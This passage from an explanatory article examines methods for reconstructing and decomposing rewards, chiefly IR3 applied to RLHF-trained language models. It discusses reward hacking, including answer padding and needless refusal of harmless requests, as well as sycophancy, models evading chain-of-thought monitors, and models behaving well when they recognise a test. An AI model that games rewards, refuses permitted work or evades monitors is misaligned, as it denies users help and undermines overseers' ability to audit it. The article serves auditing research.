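That may be fine for the benchmark, whose task is called ClockTimerEntry, but a user who wants an alarm in five minutes needs the timer to start. If all the experts pressed "Start", their final screens would fit this reward and a reward for a running timer equally well, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Reading the code reveals this ambiguity, but resolving it requires asking the user or collecting further examples.

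Comments can also be wrong. In the program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the language model labelled one line a "bonus" for negative values of feature 0. The line adds 2 × min(0, x), which is a penalty when x is negative, and a later line subtracts another half point per unit. A value of −1 therefore lowers the reward by 2.5 points, compared with 2 points for a value of 1. If this program produced the Hopper score in the table, an agent can do nearly as well as one trained on the true reward even when a comment describes a component of the learned reward backwards.

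The same program penalises several features because, according to its comments, they were typical of learners. These penalties describe how earlier agents differed from the expert, which may have nothing to do with the expert's goal. The penalty lines also identify features only by number, so a reader needs the simulator's documentation to know what each feature measures.

Sapora and colleagues did not test whether people can find faults like these. They call the programs inherently interpretable because programs are code, but other researchers are more cautious. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes Eureka's approach as lacking interpretability, although Eureka also produces code. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* (2025) concedes that rewards written by language models are partly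 a black box. One of its programs multiplies the reward by 1.2 at the first step of a payment check and by 0.9 at the next. A reader can see that early detection is worth more, but not why the factor is 1.2 rather than 2.

Code is also badly suited to images. Sapora and colleagues give the example of rewarding a robot for going to a cat, and suggest letting programs call image-recognition networks. A function named `cat_visible` would be easy to read, but its result would depend on a network that is hard to interpret. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) avoids raw images by giving its reward programs the motion extracted from video. A language model revises the program's structure, and a separate optimiser fits its numerical parameters to a few demonstrations. The program serves as the potential in potential-based shaping.

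### Splitting a reward program that already exists

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, had a language model rewrite a designer's reward program so that it returns several named components instead of one total. Their system uses the components to answer questions about a trained agent in plain language. The test agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and has to keep the lower two at target levels. Its reward is

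$$r = -\left(100e_1^2 + 100e_2^2 + \lVert\Delta u\rVert^2\right)$$

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two water levels and Δu is the change in the pump settings. With errors of 0.3 and 0.1 and a change of size 0.5, the components are −9, −1 and −0.25, and the total is −10.25.

TalkToAgent simulates what the agent will do next and adds up the discounted rewards for each component. When a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve at one moment, the system replied that it was mainly correcting the level in tank 2 and accepting larger pump changes to do so. These totals are accurate if the simulator is, but they do not determine the agent's actions, because the neural network that chooses its pump settings does not use them.

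An auditor can check that a split is complete by running the original program and the new one on the same states and comparing the totals. Kim and colleagues do not describe such a test. They write that a second language model checks the generated rewards and policies, but the instructions they publish for it mention only policies. They measured how often the system chose the right type of explanation for a question (97.5% at best, over 90 questions), but they report no study with users.

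The choice of test states matters. Suppose a language model splits the timer program into points for the tab, the digits and success, but adds the success points to the other two when they should replace them. For a correct five-minute timer, the components then add up to 100.9, while the original program returns 100. The totals agree on all the unfinished screens in the table, so an auditor who tested only those would miss the error. With a short formula like the tank reward, she can use algebra to prove that the totals match in every state.

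Equal totals don't show that the components are labeled correctly. If the language model swapped the labels of the two tanks, the total would still be −10.25, but the chart would show each tank's penalty under the other's label. To catch this, the auditor can change one input at a time. Raising the error in tank 1 from 0.3 to 0.4 should change that tank's component from −9 to −16 and leave the others unchanged.

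This test works for the tanks because each component has its own inputs. In the fraud program, the factor of 1.2 applies to the whole reward, so 10 points at the first step become 12. The extra 2 points could be treated as a separate component for speed or as part of the value of catching fraud. Both versions match the original program exactly, so the analyst has to choose between them.

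## IR3: reconstructing and decomposing the reward behind a language model

Nobody can rewrite the reward behind a chatbot as a short program, because that reward is usually a neural network. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one score, to give the preferred answer the higher score. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its last stage has the objective

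$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(x,\tau)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

Here x is a prompt, τ an answer, R* the reward model's score, and π₀ the language model before this stage. The second term measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this change.

The reward model only approximates people's judgement. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer longer ones, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores, and the language model will learn to pad its answers, which is an example of reward hacking. An auditor who has the language model but not the reward model can treat it as a demonstrator and use IRL to infer the reward it learned to maximize.

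### Early attempts with language models

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied adversarial IRL to a model that summarises news articles, then averaged the learned rewards by part of speech. Possessive words such as "whose" had the highest average reward. But a copy trained on the learned reward scored 14.21 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 42.80 for the original, so there is little reason to think the reward captured what the original was doing.

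Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) obtained better reconstructions in *Insights from the Inverse*. They used RLHF to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The rewards they reconstructed distinguished toxic sentences from harmless ones with 84% and 89% accuracy. On one set of prompts, RLHF lowered the smaller model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%. Retraining the pre-RLHF model on the reconstructed reward lowered it to 6.2%. RLHF had lowered the larger model's probability only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so there was little improvement to recover.

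However, the researchers paired harmless outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the earlier one, so the pairs already reflected the goal that the method was meant to recover. If RLHF had also taught the model to flatter its users, these pairs would still have produced a reward mainly about toxicity.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well, but some mostly penalised toxic text while others mostly rewarded harmless text. All eight came from one training run on the same data, so these differences reflect the optimiser, not people. That makes it hard to accept the researchers' view that the variety is a strength because each reward could represent a different human preference. The rewards were also weighted sums of the network's internal activations, which have no ready-made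 names, so an auditor could not read reasons from the weights.

### Comparing answers from before and after training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems in *IR³*. Their method, Interpretable Reward Reconstruction and Rectification (IR3), learns a reward from answers that nobody has sorted by quality and splits it into parts that can be named.

For each prompt, they sample one answer from the language model after RLHF and K answers, usually four, from the version before it. A separate network of 98 million parameters scores all five. Training teaches this network to pick out the answer from the trained model, where the probability of choosing answer i is

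$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{R(x,\tau_j)}}$$

If the trained model's answer scores 2.9 and the others score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the network assigns that answer a probability of about 71%. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability, using 50,000 sets of answers by default.

It may seem odd that a score for guessing which model wrote an answer should count as a reward. The link comes from the maximum-entropy model, under which RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

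$$\pi_E(\tau\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau\mid x)\,e^{R^*(x,\tau)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

An answer that RLHF made 20 times as likely must therefore have a higher reward than one it made twice as likely, by β ln(20/2) ≈ 2.3β. A perfect guesser would use the same ratio, an answer's probability after RLHF divided by its probability before, to tell the two models apart. The method never has to compute Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, because Z(x) cancels in the formula for P(i).

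Beigi and colleagues assume that the auditor can sample answers but cannot see the original reward model or the training records. An auditor who can also read each model's probabilities could compute the ratio directly for any answer and check it against the network's score.

Even perfect training leaves one constant per prompt undetermined, because adding 10 to every answer's score for the same prompt changes none of the probabilities. Scores can therefore be compared only between answers to the same prompt. Beigi and colleagues say that IR3 needs to recover only an objective that faithfully explains how the behaviour changed, not the exact reward used in training. If RLHF made the model use more bullet points, the learned reward will favour bullet points, whether or not the original reward did.

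### Splitting the score into a scorecard

The last step of the reward network is a weighted sum of its internal activity h. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates h as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ. Multiplying through by the network's final weights w turns this into a scorecard:

$$\hat R(x,\tau) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,\tau) + c, \qquad \omega_i = w^\top d_i$$

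The weight ωᵢ is the same for every prompt and answer. Here is an invented example with three active features, where the constant c is 0:

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Vague wording | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unneeded caveats | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | | | 2.9 |

The contributions add up to the SAE's version of the score, which may differ from the network's own. The SAE's training gives extra weight to errors that would change the score, but Beigi and colleagues don't report how large the remaining errors are, so we don't know how far the scorecard's total is from the network's score.

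The scorecard describes a model of what RLHF changed. Its features belong to the separate reward network, and the language model does not add up the scorecard's numbers when it writes.

To find features responsible for reward hacking, the auditor needs a set of answers already known to be hacked, of which 100 to 500 may be enough. For each feature, she takes its average contribution on those answers, H̄ᵢ, and compares it with its mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over the data used to train the SAE:

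$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to σᵢ to avoid division by zero.) The rule flags a feature if H̄ᵢ is positive and Hᵢ is above 2. Suppose caveats contribute an average of 1.8 in hacked answers but usually contribute 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then H is (1.8 − 0.4)/0.5 = 2.8, so the rule flags the feature. Answering the question contributes almost as much in hacked answers, but if it usually contributes 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, its H is about 0.2, and the rule doesn't flag it. The score of 2.9 therefore splits into 1.8 points from the flagged feature and 1.1 from the rest.

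The rule can miss answers that gain reward by avoiding a penalty. Suppose a feature for factual errors usually contributes −1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and hacked answers avoid the penalty by saying nothing that anyone could check. If the feature's average in those answers is −0.1, H is 3.0, but the rule excludes the feature because its average is negative. Beigi and colleagues justify this exclusion on the grounds that such features represent legitimate alignment. The penalty may well be legitimate, but the scorecard then has no entry for how the hacked answers avoided it.

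The undetermined constant causes a different problem. If most hacked answers are to medical questions, a feature that detects medical topics will be unusually active on them. This feature adds about the same amount to the reward for every answer to a given prompt, so the training data barely constrain its weight. If that weight is positive, the rule can flag the topic as a hack. Comparing hacked and ordinary answers to the same prompts, as a reward difference explanation would, removes this source of error.

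### Does the total match a known reward?

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five existing reward models. They then compared each reward model with the reward that IR3 learned without access to it. They also retrained the original Llama-2 on the learned reward and had GPT-4 choose between this model's answers and those of the model trained on the existing reward model. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 chose each model's answers equally often.

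| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Same choice between two answers | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, the correlation is at least 0.89 in all configurations and the win rates are within two percentage points of 50%. However, only one of the five configurations reaches that correlation, and two of the win rates fall outside that range. The results are still good. The learned and known rewards placed mostly the same answers in the top tenth (89% to 93% overlap), where reward hacking is most likely. Correlations were nearly the same with two other language models as with Llama-2. The correlation fell to 0.79 with 5,000 sets of answers instead of 50,000.

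A comparison with other methods makes retraining look less complete. The model before RLHF scored 2.15 on the known reward, the model after RLHF scored 4.55, and the model retrained with IR3 scored 4.41. Retraining therefore recovered 94% of the gain, although Beigi and colleagues claim 96% to 99%. The original Llama-2's answers were 0.046 away from the RLHF-trained model's on one measure of distance, and the retrained model's were 0.024 away, so about half the distance remained. The appendix puts the decimal point in different places for some of these distances, so they may contain misprints.

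These results are not evidence that the split is right, because the researchers retrained Llama-2 on the undivided score, without using the SAE. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, has no components, yet it did slightly better than IR3, with 4.52 points and a win rate of 49.6%. Since points can move between components without changing the total, any number of different splits would have passed this test equally well.

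### Detecting hacked answers

A more relevant test of the flagged features is whether they can separate hacked answers from ordinary ones. Beigi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of hacking: gaining a high score on a flawed reward while the score on a trusted reward falls behind, padding answers, and refusing harmless requests. They measured detection by the probability that a random hacked answer gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

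| Kind of hacking | Flagged features | Reward model's score | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padding | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Needless refusal | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The simple rule depended on the kind of hacking. For padding, it was length. The flagged features beat both alternatives every time. But IR3 also had labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples would have been a fairer comparison. Beigi and colleagues don't report one.

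They also claim a precision above 90%, but define it in two ways. In the abstract, it is the share of flagged features that really are hacking features, and in the introduction, the share of flagged answers that really are hacked. Neither the results nor the appendix contains a figure for either. Measuring the first would require knowing which features are truly responsible for hacking, and the experiments include no such list. For the second, the nearest result is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall (the share of hacked answers caught). It is 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78 for the three kinds of hacking. These averages are below 90%, though precision could exceed 90% at a strict threshold that misses many hacked answers.

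The need for labelled examples also limits what an auditor can discover. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these examples requires some idea of what hacking looks like, so IR3 may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. A set of padded answers gives IR3 a strong hint to look for padding, although the researchers write elsewhere that it found distinct patterns without being told what to look for.

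### Names from GPT-4o

The rule flagged 22 features for padding and 19 for needless refusal. To name each feature, the researchers collected the 100 passages that activated it most and asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to summarise what the passages had in common. They then grouped features with similar names. The padding groups were elaboration, restatement, caveats and list-like padding, and the refusal groups were refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases.

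All the passages shown to GPT-4o came from the hacked answers, so its name for a feature could be too narrow. For example, a feature might respond to any numbered list. Nearly all the lists in a collection of padded answers will be padding, so "list-like padding" will seem a fair description. The same feature might respond just as strongly to the steps of a recipe, but GPT-4o would not be shown any. An auditor who trusted the name could end up penalising useful lists.

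Neither the paper nor its appendix reports that anyone checked the names or used a scorecard to audit a model. People in the driving and Pacman studies read reward bars with correct labels. Here GPT-4o generated the names, so a reader who understands the chart may still reach a false conclusion if a name is wrong.

The researchers repeated each reconstruction with three random seeds and report narrow error ranges for the totals. It would be somewhat reassuring if the SAEs had also flagged the same features each time, but the researchers don't say whether this happened.

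*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides independent evidence that gives a further reason for caution. Nadaf divided the score that each of two published reward models, ArmoRM and Skywork, gave an answer among the 64 main components of the network's layers. He then replaced each component's activity with its activity on a worse answer and measured how much the score changed. If the additive breakdown identified causes, components with larger contributions would produce larger changes, but the average rank correlation between contribution and change was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, a component of the last layer contributed the most, 5.60 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of its counterpart in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points, because every later layer depends on the first.

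This experiment used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities, and its components were parts of layers, not SAE features. Nadaf derives the same SAE scorecard formula as Beigi and colleagues but has not yet tested it. He also notes that SAEs lose information.

IR3's features sit directly before the final weighted sum, so deleting the caveat feature there lowers the score by exactly 1.8. An auditor is more likely to ask whether deleting the caveats from the answer would have the same effect. That edit changes the input to the first layer and could alter many features at once, so the score could change by a different amount. Beigi and colleagues don't report testing such an edit.

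### Removing the flagged features

They did, however, retrain models on altered rewards, which is the best evidence for the split. Suppose a plainer answer to the same prompt scores 1.6, all of it clean. Under the original reward, the padded answer scores higher, 2.9 to 1.6. Removing the flagged feature leaves the padded answer with only 1.1 points, so the plainer answer now ranks first. Subtracting the flagged points as a penalty lowers the padded answer's score further, to 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7.

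IR3 has two more remedies. One caps the average flagged contribution and automatically raises the penalty whenever the model exceeds the cap. The other samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the best penalised score, and trains the model to imitate it, which takes much less computation.

| Training | Excess of flawed over trusted reward | Answers both longer and worse | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
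|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.86 | 42% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Flagged features removed | 0.62 | 21% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 16% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Flagged features capped | 0.45 | 15% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Imitating clean answers | 0.71 | 24% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

InfoRM had the best results among the older remedies, with an excess of 1.08 and a refusal rate of 14.5% for harmless requests. With a direct penalty on length, 32% of answers were still longer and worse than an alternative.

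Hacking fell sharply once training stopped rewarding the flagged features, so together they evidently capture much of what the model was exploiting. But the researchers penalised them as a group, which doesn't test whether each feature is labelled correctly. Answers would also get shorter if all 22 padding features only tracked length in slightly different ways, and the distinction between "restatement" and "caveats" would then be meaningless. Beigi and colleagues don't report removing features one at a time, or removing an equal number of features that the rule had not flagged.

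### Named attributes in ArmoRM

The naming problem becomes smaller if people choose the components before training. ArmoRM, one of the five reward models in the IR3 tests, works this way. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it on answers with separate ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second small network reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count:

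$$R(x,\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,\tau) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,\tau)\big)$$

The weights g are nonnegative and sum to 1. The λ terms correct for verbosity, because most of the attributes rose with it. Each λ is chosen so that the corrected attribute is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

If an answer's predicted helpfulness is 0.8, its verbosity is 0.6 and the penalty λ is 0.5, its corrected helpfulness is 0.8 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5. If its corrected safety is 0.2, the total is 0.47 for a maths question with weights of 90% on helpfulness and 10% on safety. For a risky question with weights of 30% and 70%, the total is 0.29. IR3's weights are fixed, so they cannot directly represent this change in weighting between questions, which may partly explain why ArmoRM was the hardest of the five for IR3 to reconstruct.

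ArmoRM's breakdown accounts for the reward model's entire score, because the model computes that score by adding up these terms. Decomposing the score didn't make the model less accurate. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model from which Wang and colleagues built it.

That test does not check whether the labels are accurate. Although the ratings define what "honesty" was supposed to mean, the network may predict them from something that accompanies them, such as a confident tone. The link with verbosity shows that such overlaps occur, and the correction removes only that link, on average, for one dataset. Nadaf found further overlap between the directions of four qualities inside ArmoRM, with cosine similarities from 0.34 to 0.95, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.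 The prompt-dependent weights also come from a neural network, so a reader can see that safety counted for 70% but not why.

ArmoRM's 19 attributes are known, so the researchers could have tested IR3's decomposition directly by checking whether any SAE features tracked them. They report only how well the total scores matched. A language model trained on ArmoRM may also respond to some attributes more than others, so ArmoRM's chart explains the scores the model received in training, but not necessarily its choices.

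### Weighing honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, also named the components beforehand but applied them to language models' choices. They borrowed a model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people. In a typical question, a friend asks how her cake tasted, the speaker privately gives it one star out of five, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The probability of an utterance u grows with its total utility:

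$$P(u\mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

The informational utility is higher if the listener can work out the speaker's true opinion s. The social utility is higher if the listener thinks the speaker liked the cake. The presentational utility is higher if the speaker appears to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness, given by φ, which ranges from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure honesty). The parameter α sets how consistently the speaker chooses the best option. This is the maximum-entropy model from IRL with three components whose formulas are fixed in advance.

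In an invented example that leaves out presentation, "terrible" gives the friend an 80% chance of guessing one star and leaves her expecting 1.2 stars on average. "Not amazing" gives her a 30% chance and leaves her expecting 2.3. The informational utilities are the logarithms of the two chances, −0.22 and −1.20, and the kindness utilities are the expected stars. A speaker with weights of 0.7 for information and 0.3 for kindness gives "terrible" a total of 0.20 and "not amazing" −0.15, and so prefers "terrible". With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are 0.63 and 0.90, and the speaker prefers the softer "not amazing". Researchers can estimate the weights from choices over many such questions.

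They fitted the model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and to open models at several points during preference training. The commercial models put more weight on appearing honest with a small reasoning budget than with none (φ was about 0.23 higher). In the open models, most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the training method. On held-out data from the commercial models, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. This is a weak test because it doesn't compare these three utilities with any other set.

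The researchers also used instructions to change the models' goals. When they told a model to be informative, the informational weight rose, as expected. When they told it to make someone feel good, mainly the presentational weight rose, the informational weight fell and φ moved closer to kindness. The social weight was low, whereas in people it had followed the instruction to be kind. Murthy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, in which the model gives more weight to seeming kind than to making the listener feel good.

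That may be so, or the fit may not separate the two motives, since a soft answer serves both. The researchers warn that the weights can be hard to estimate reliably in models this complex. They also say that the three utilities, which they took from studies of people, may not be the best ones for describing language models. An auditor who looked only at the bar labelled "social" would have missed the instruction to be kind. Naming components beforehand avoids the guesswork of GPT-4o's labels, but someone still has to check that each component changes with the goal it is named after.

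The method is also limited in scope because it needs a short list of possible utterances and a formula for each utility. The researchers ran into technical difficulties when they tried to have models generate the utterances. IR3 accepts any text and finds its features automatically, but the features don't come with known meanings.

### How far these tests are from current models

The main IR3 experiments used Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023 that, after RLHF, solved about 43% of the school-level maths problems in GSM8K. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems. No result for Llama-2-7B, let alone for the much smaller models that Joselowitz and colleagues studied, shows that the same methods would recover what a model like Astra has learned to pursue.

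Astra's design may also differ. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, and that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. This would not directly affect IR3, which needs only the model's answers. A bigger obstacle is that IR3 needs answers from before and after the training stage under audit, so an outside auditor would have to get the earlier model from the developer. An agent that works on a task for hours also produces a far longer record than a single reply, and the reward network would have to score all of it.

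The limits of current monitoring are a practical reason to keep working on such methods. Developers now often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In its September 2026 safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when the evaluators had instructed them to. OpenAI concluded that developers need techniques for auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

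IR3 relies on the model's behaviour on the prompts the auditor chooses, not on the model's account of its own reasoning. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the sampled answers will all be good, and IR3 will reconstruct the reward for behaving well in tests.

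## Tests that separate a faithful decomposition from a plausible one

A wrong chart of reward components looks just like a correct one, so an auditor needs tests that a wrong chart would fail. Each test below checks only part of what makes a chart faithful, so a chart can pass several and still mislead.

### Adding up the parts and counting what the agent collects

The simplest test is to add up the components in a sample of states and compare each total with the original score. This checks whether the decomposition is complete. A gap matters if it is large compared with the margin between actions. Pulling out from behind the lorry scores 0.7 points more than the next-best action, so totals that were off by 0.4 in opposite directions for the two actions could favour the wrong one. The test can't detect swapped labels or points moved between components.

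To check that the bars are accurate, the auditor compares each one with the reward of that type the agent goes on to collect. Cliffworld was small enough to calculate these amounts exactly. In a larger simulator, she can put the agent in the same state many times, make it take the action, let it continue by itself, and average what it collects. This would quickly expose phantom gold, but rare events take many runs to measure. If the agent crashes once in every 1,000 drives, an auditor who runs 1,000 drives has a 37% chance of seeing no crash. The test also doesn't check whether IRL inferred the right reward. If it inferred the wrong one, the bars can match that reward perfectly and still misdescribe the demonstrator.

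### How far a weight must fall before the choice flips

A reward difference explanation (RDX) also predicts what would happen if one component counted for more or less. Suppose the differences between two actions add up to Δ, and component c contributes Δ_c. Multiplying that component's weight by k changes the total to Δ − (1 − k)Δ_c, which reaches zero when

$$k = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_c}$$

For pulling out compared with staying, Δ is 0.7.

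| Component | Difference | Choice flips when its weight is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | +3.6 | less than 0.81 |
| Fuel | −1.9 | more than 1.37 |
| Risk | −1.0 | more than 1.70 |

The weight on progress therefore has to fall by just over 19% before staying behind the lorry scores higher than pulling out. At 90% of the original weight, pulling out still scores 3.24 − 2.9 = 0.34 points more. At 70%, it scores 0.38 points less. If the agent stays behind the lorry at 90%, or pulls out at 70%, the explanation is wrong.

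The test checks whether the chart is operative, not whether its bars are accurate. In the simplified Good Citizen example, the car's HRA chart gave keeping the lane an advantage of 8 points for the right-hand lane and a disadvantage of 3 for lane changes, so the choice should flip when the right-hand lane's weight falls below 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. With correct bars, the disadvantage is 5.7 and the choice flips at about 0.71. If a designer halves the weight and retrains the car by HRA, the car makes the same mistake and keeps its lane as the chart predicts, so the chart passes. But the car earns 40 points, when it could earn about 49 by changing lanes on every move.

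In a task with many moves, retraining can also change what the agent does later, so its choice in a given state may not flip exactly where the formula predicts. If an analyst split a learned score into parts afterwards, as Beigi and colleagues did, changing the weight of "speed" changes only the part she labeled speed.

An experimenter can test a human driver's decomposition by changing the road, since her reward weights can't be changed directly. If slower traffic cuts the second-move progress in the overtaking lane from 6 to 5, the progress advantage falls to 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 2.7, and staying in lane scores 0.2 higher than pulling out. Under the maximum-entropy model, the driver should then pull out about 45% of the time, compared with 67% before. Around 80 drives in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If she pulls out just as often in slow traffic, the chart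 does not describe her, but the experimenter still couldn't tell whether she cares less about progress than the chart indicates or simply hasn't noticed the slower traffic.

### Planting a reward and trying to recover it

A researcher can test whether an IRL method recovers the true reward by writing a reward function, training an agent on it, giving the method only the agent's behaviour, and comparing the reward it infers with the original. Bica and colleagues did this with a simulated doctor, and Beigi and colleagues with five known reward models. Success shows only that the method works on demonstrators like the one tested. If the comparison covers only the total reward, it also doesn't test whether the method split that reward into the right components.

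A learned reward can match the true reward very closely and still follow the wrong rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. They trained a network to predict the reward from images of the grid before and after each move. The network learned from the true rewards, which should be easier than inferring them from behaviour, and its predictions were close to the truth.

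But the network's gradients showed that it relied almost entirely on the image after the move, which was strange because an agent that has arrived covers the goal, so only the earlier image shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network gave 1 point whenever it saw no goal. They tested this with drawn images of situations that never occur in the game. When they deleted the goal, the network gave nearly 1 point, although the agent had reached nothing. When they drew two goals and put the agent on one, the network gave nearly 0. With many goals, it gave a negative reward. A bar labelled "reached the goal" would have been correct on every ordinary move but described the wrong rule.

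The comparison with the planted reward also has to allow for potential-based shaping, which can make a correct reward look unfamiliar. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, remove as much of the shaping as they can before anyone looks at the reward. Their method needs only to be able to evaluate the reward, and searches for the potential Φ that makes the shaped version simplest:

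$$\min_\Phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,f\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)\big]$$

Here f is either the absolute value or log(1 + |x|), and both favour rewards close to zero. Another version minimises the change in reward from one step to the next, so the displayed reward varies smoothly.

On a 10-by-10 grid with a single rewarded goal, Jenner and Gleave disguised the reward with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. It worked less well on rewards learned from preferences between trajectories, which still looked noisy, and worse still on rewards learned by adversarial IRL. They conclude that the learned rewards were not just disguised versions of the true one, because shaping could not account for the remaining noise. As a check, they preprocessed shaped versions of the true reward in a task where a car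 has to climb a hill. The results were simple and noise-free, so the noise in the learned rewards was probably real error.

However, the simplest version of a reward may not be the one the demonstrator has. The lorry rewards are 1 and 1 for staying, and −1 and 4 for pulling out. If f is the absolute value and all four moves count equally, the best potentials are 2.6 behind the lorry and 4 in the overtaking lane. The rewards become 0.74 and −1.6 for staying, and 0 and 0 for pulling out. These lead to the same choice, but they no longer show the early penalty and later gain of overtaking. An analyst who preprocesses a decomposed reward must also assign the shaping terms to components, or the components will no longer sum to the total reward. Jenner and Gleave note that shaping can make training easier or harder, so an agent trained on the original reward may not behave as one would expect from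 the simplified one.

### Carrying the reward to new dynamics

The next test trains a new agent on the learned reward in an environment with different transition dynamics, then scores that agent by the true reward. This checks whether the learned reward matches the original agent's reward closely enough to be useful elsewhere. A learned reward that includes shaping fitted to the old dynamics may fail. The test works when researchers chose the original agent's reward themselves, but not for real clinicians or drivers, whose true rewards are unknown.

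A wrong learned reward can pass a test by luck. When Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners of the grid, their network gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less elsewhere. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored highest, and an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. That test changed the layout but not the rules. The researchers also describe a rule change that would make the learned reward fail, in which touching a certain object removes every goal. The network would reward the agent for touching the object, and the agent would earn no true reward.

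In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score shown on the screen. With the score displayed, an agent trained on the learned reward reached 712 points, compared with 1,746 for an agent trained on the true reward. Without the display, the learned reward became much noisier, but an agent trained on it still reached 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues conclude that an auditor can't use tools showing what a reward depends on to determine whether the reward will still work in a new environment.

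Failure is also hard to interpret, because the new agent may have trained badly on a good reward. And since the agent trains on the total reward, the test cannot show whether the analyst divided it into the right components.

### Real charts and scrambled charts

Readers can learn nothing from a chart even when it is faithful. To test whether a chart helps, an auditor could plant a fault in an agent, for example by setting a car's collision penalty to a tenth of the intended value, and ask people to find it. One group would see the real chart, another only the car's behaviour, and a third a scrambled chart with the same components and layout but bars taken from other decisions.

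The test needs the third group because a list of components may help by itself. Someone who sees the word "collisions" may start watching for near misses, whatever the bar beside it shows. If people find the fault as often with scrambled bars as with real ones, the numbers are not helping them. None of the experiments on reward bars described earlier included such a group, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing the components named. If 30% of people find the fault with a scrambled chart and 50% with a real one, each group needs about 90 members for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The strategy-game study had about 30 in each group.

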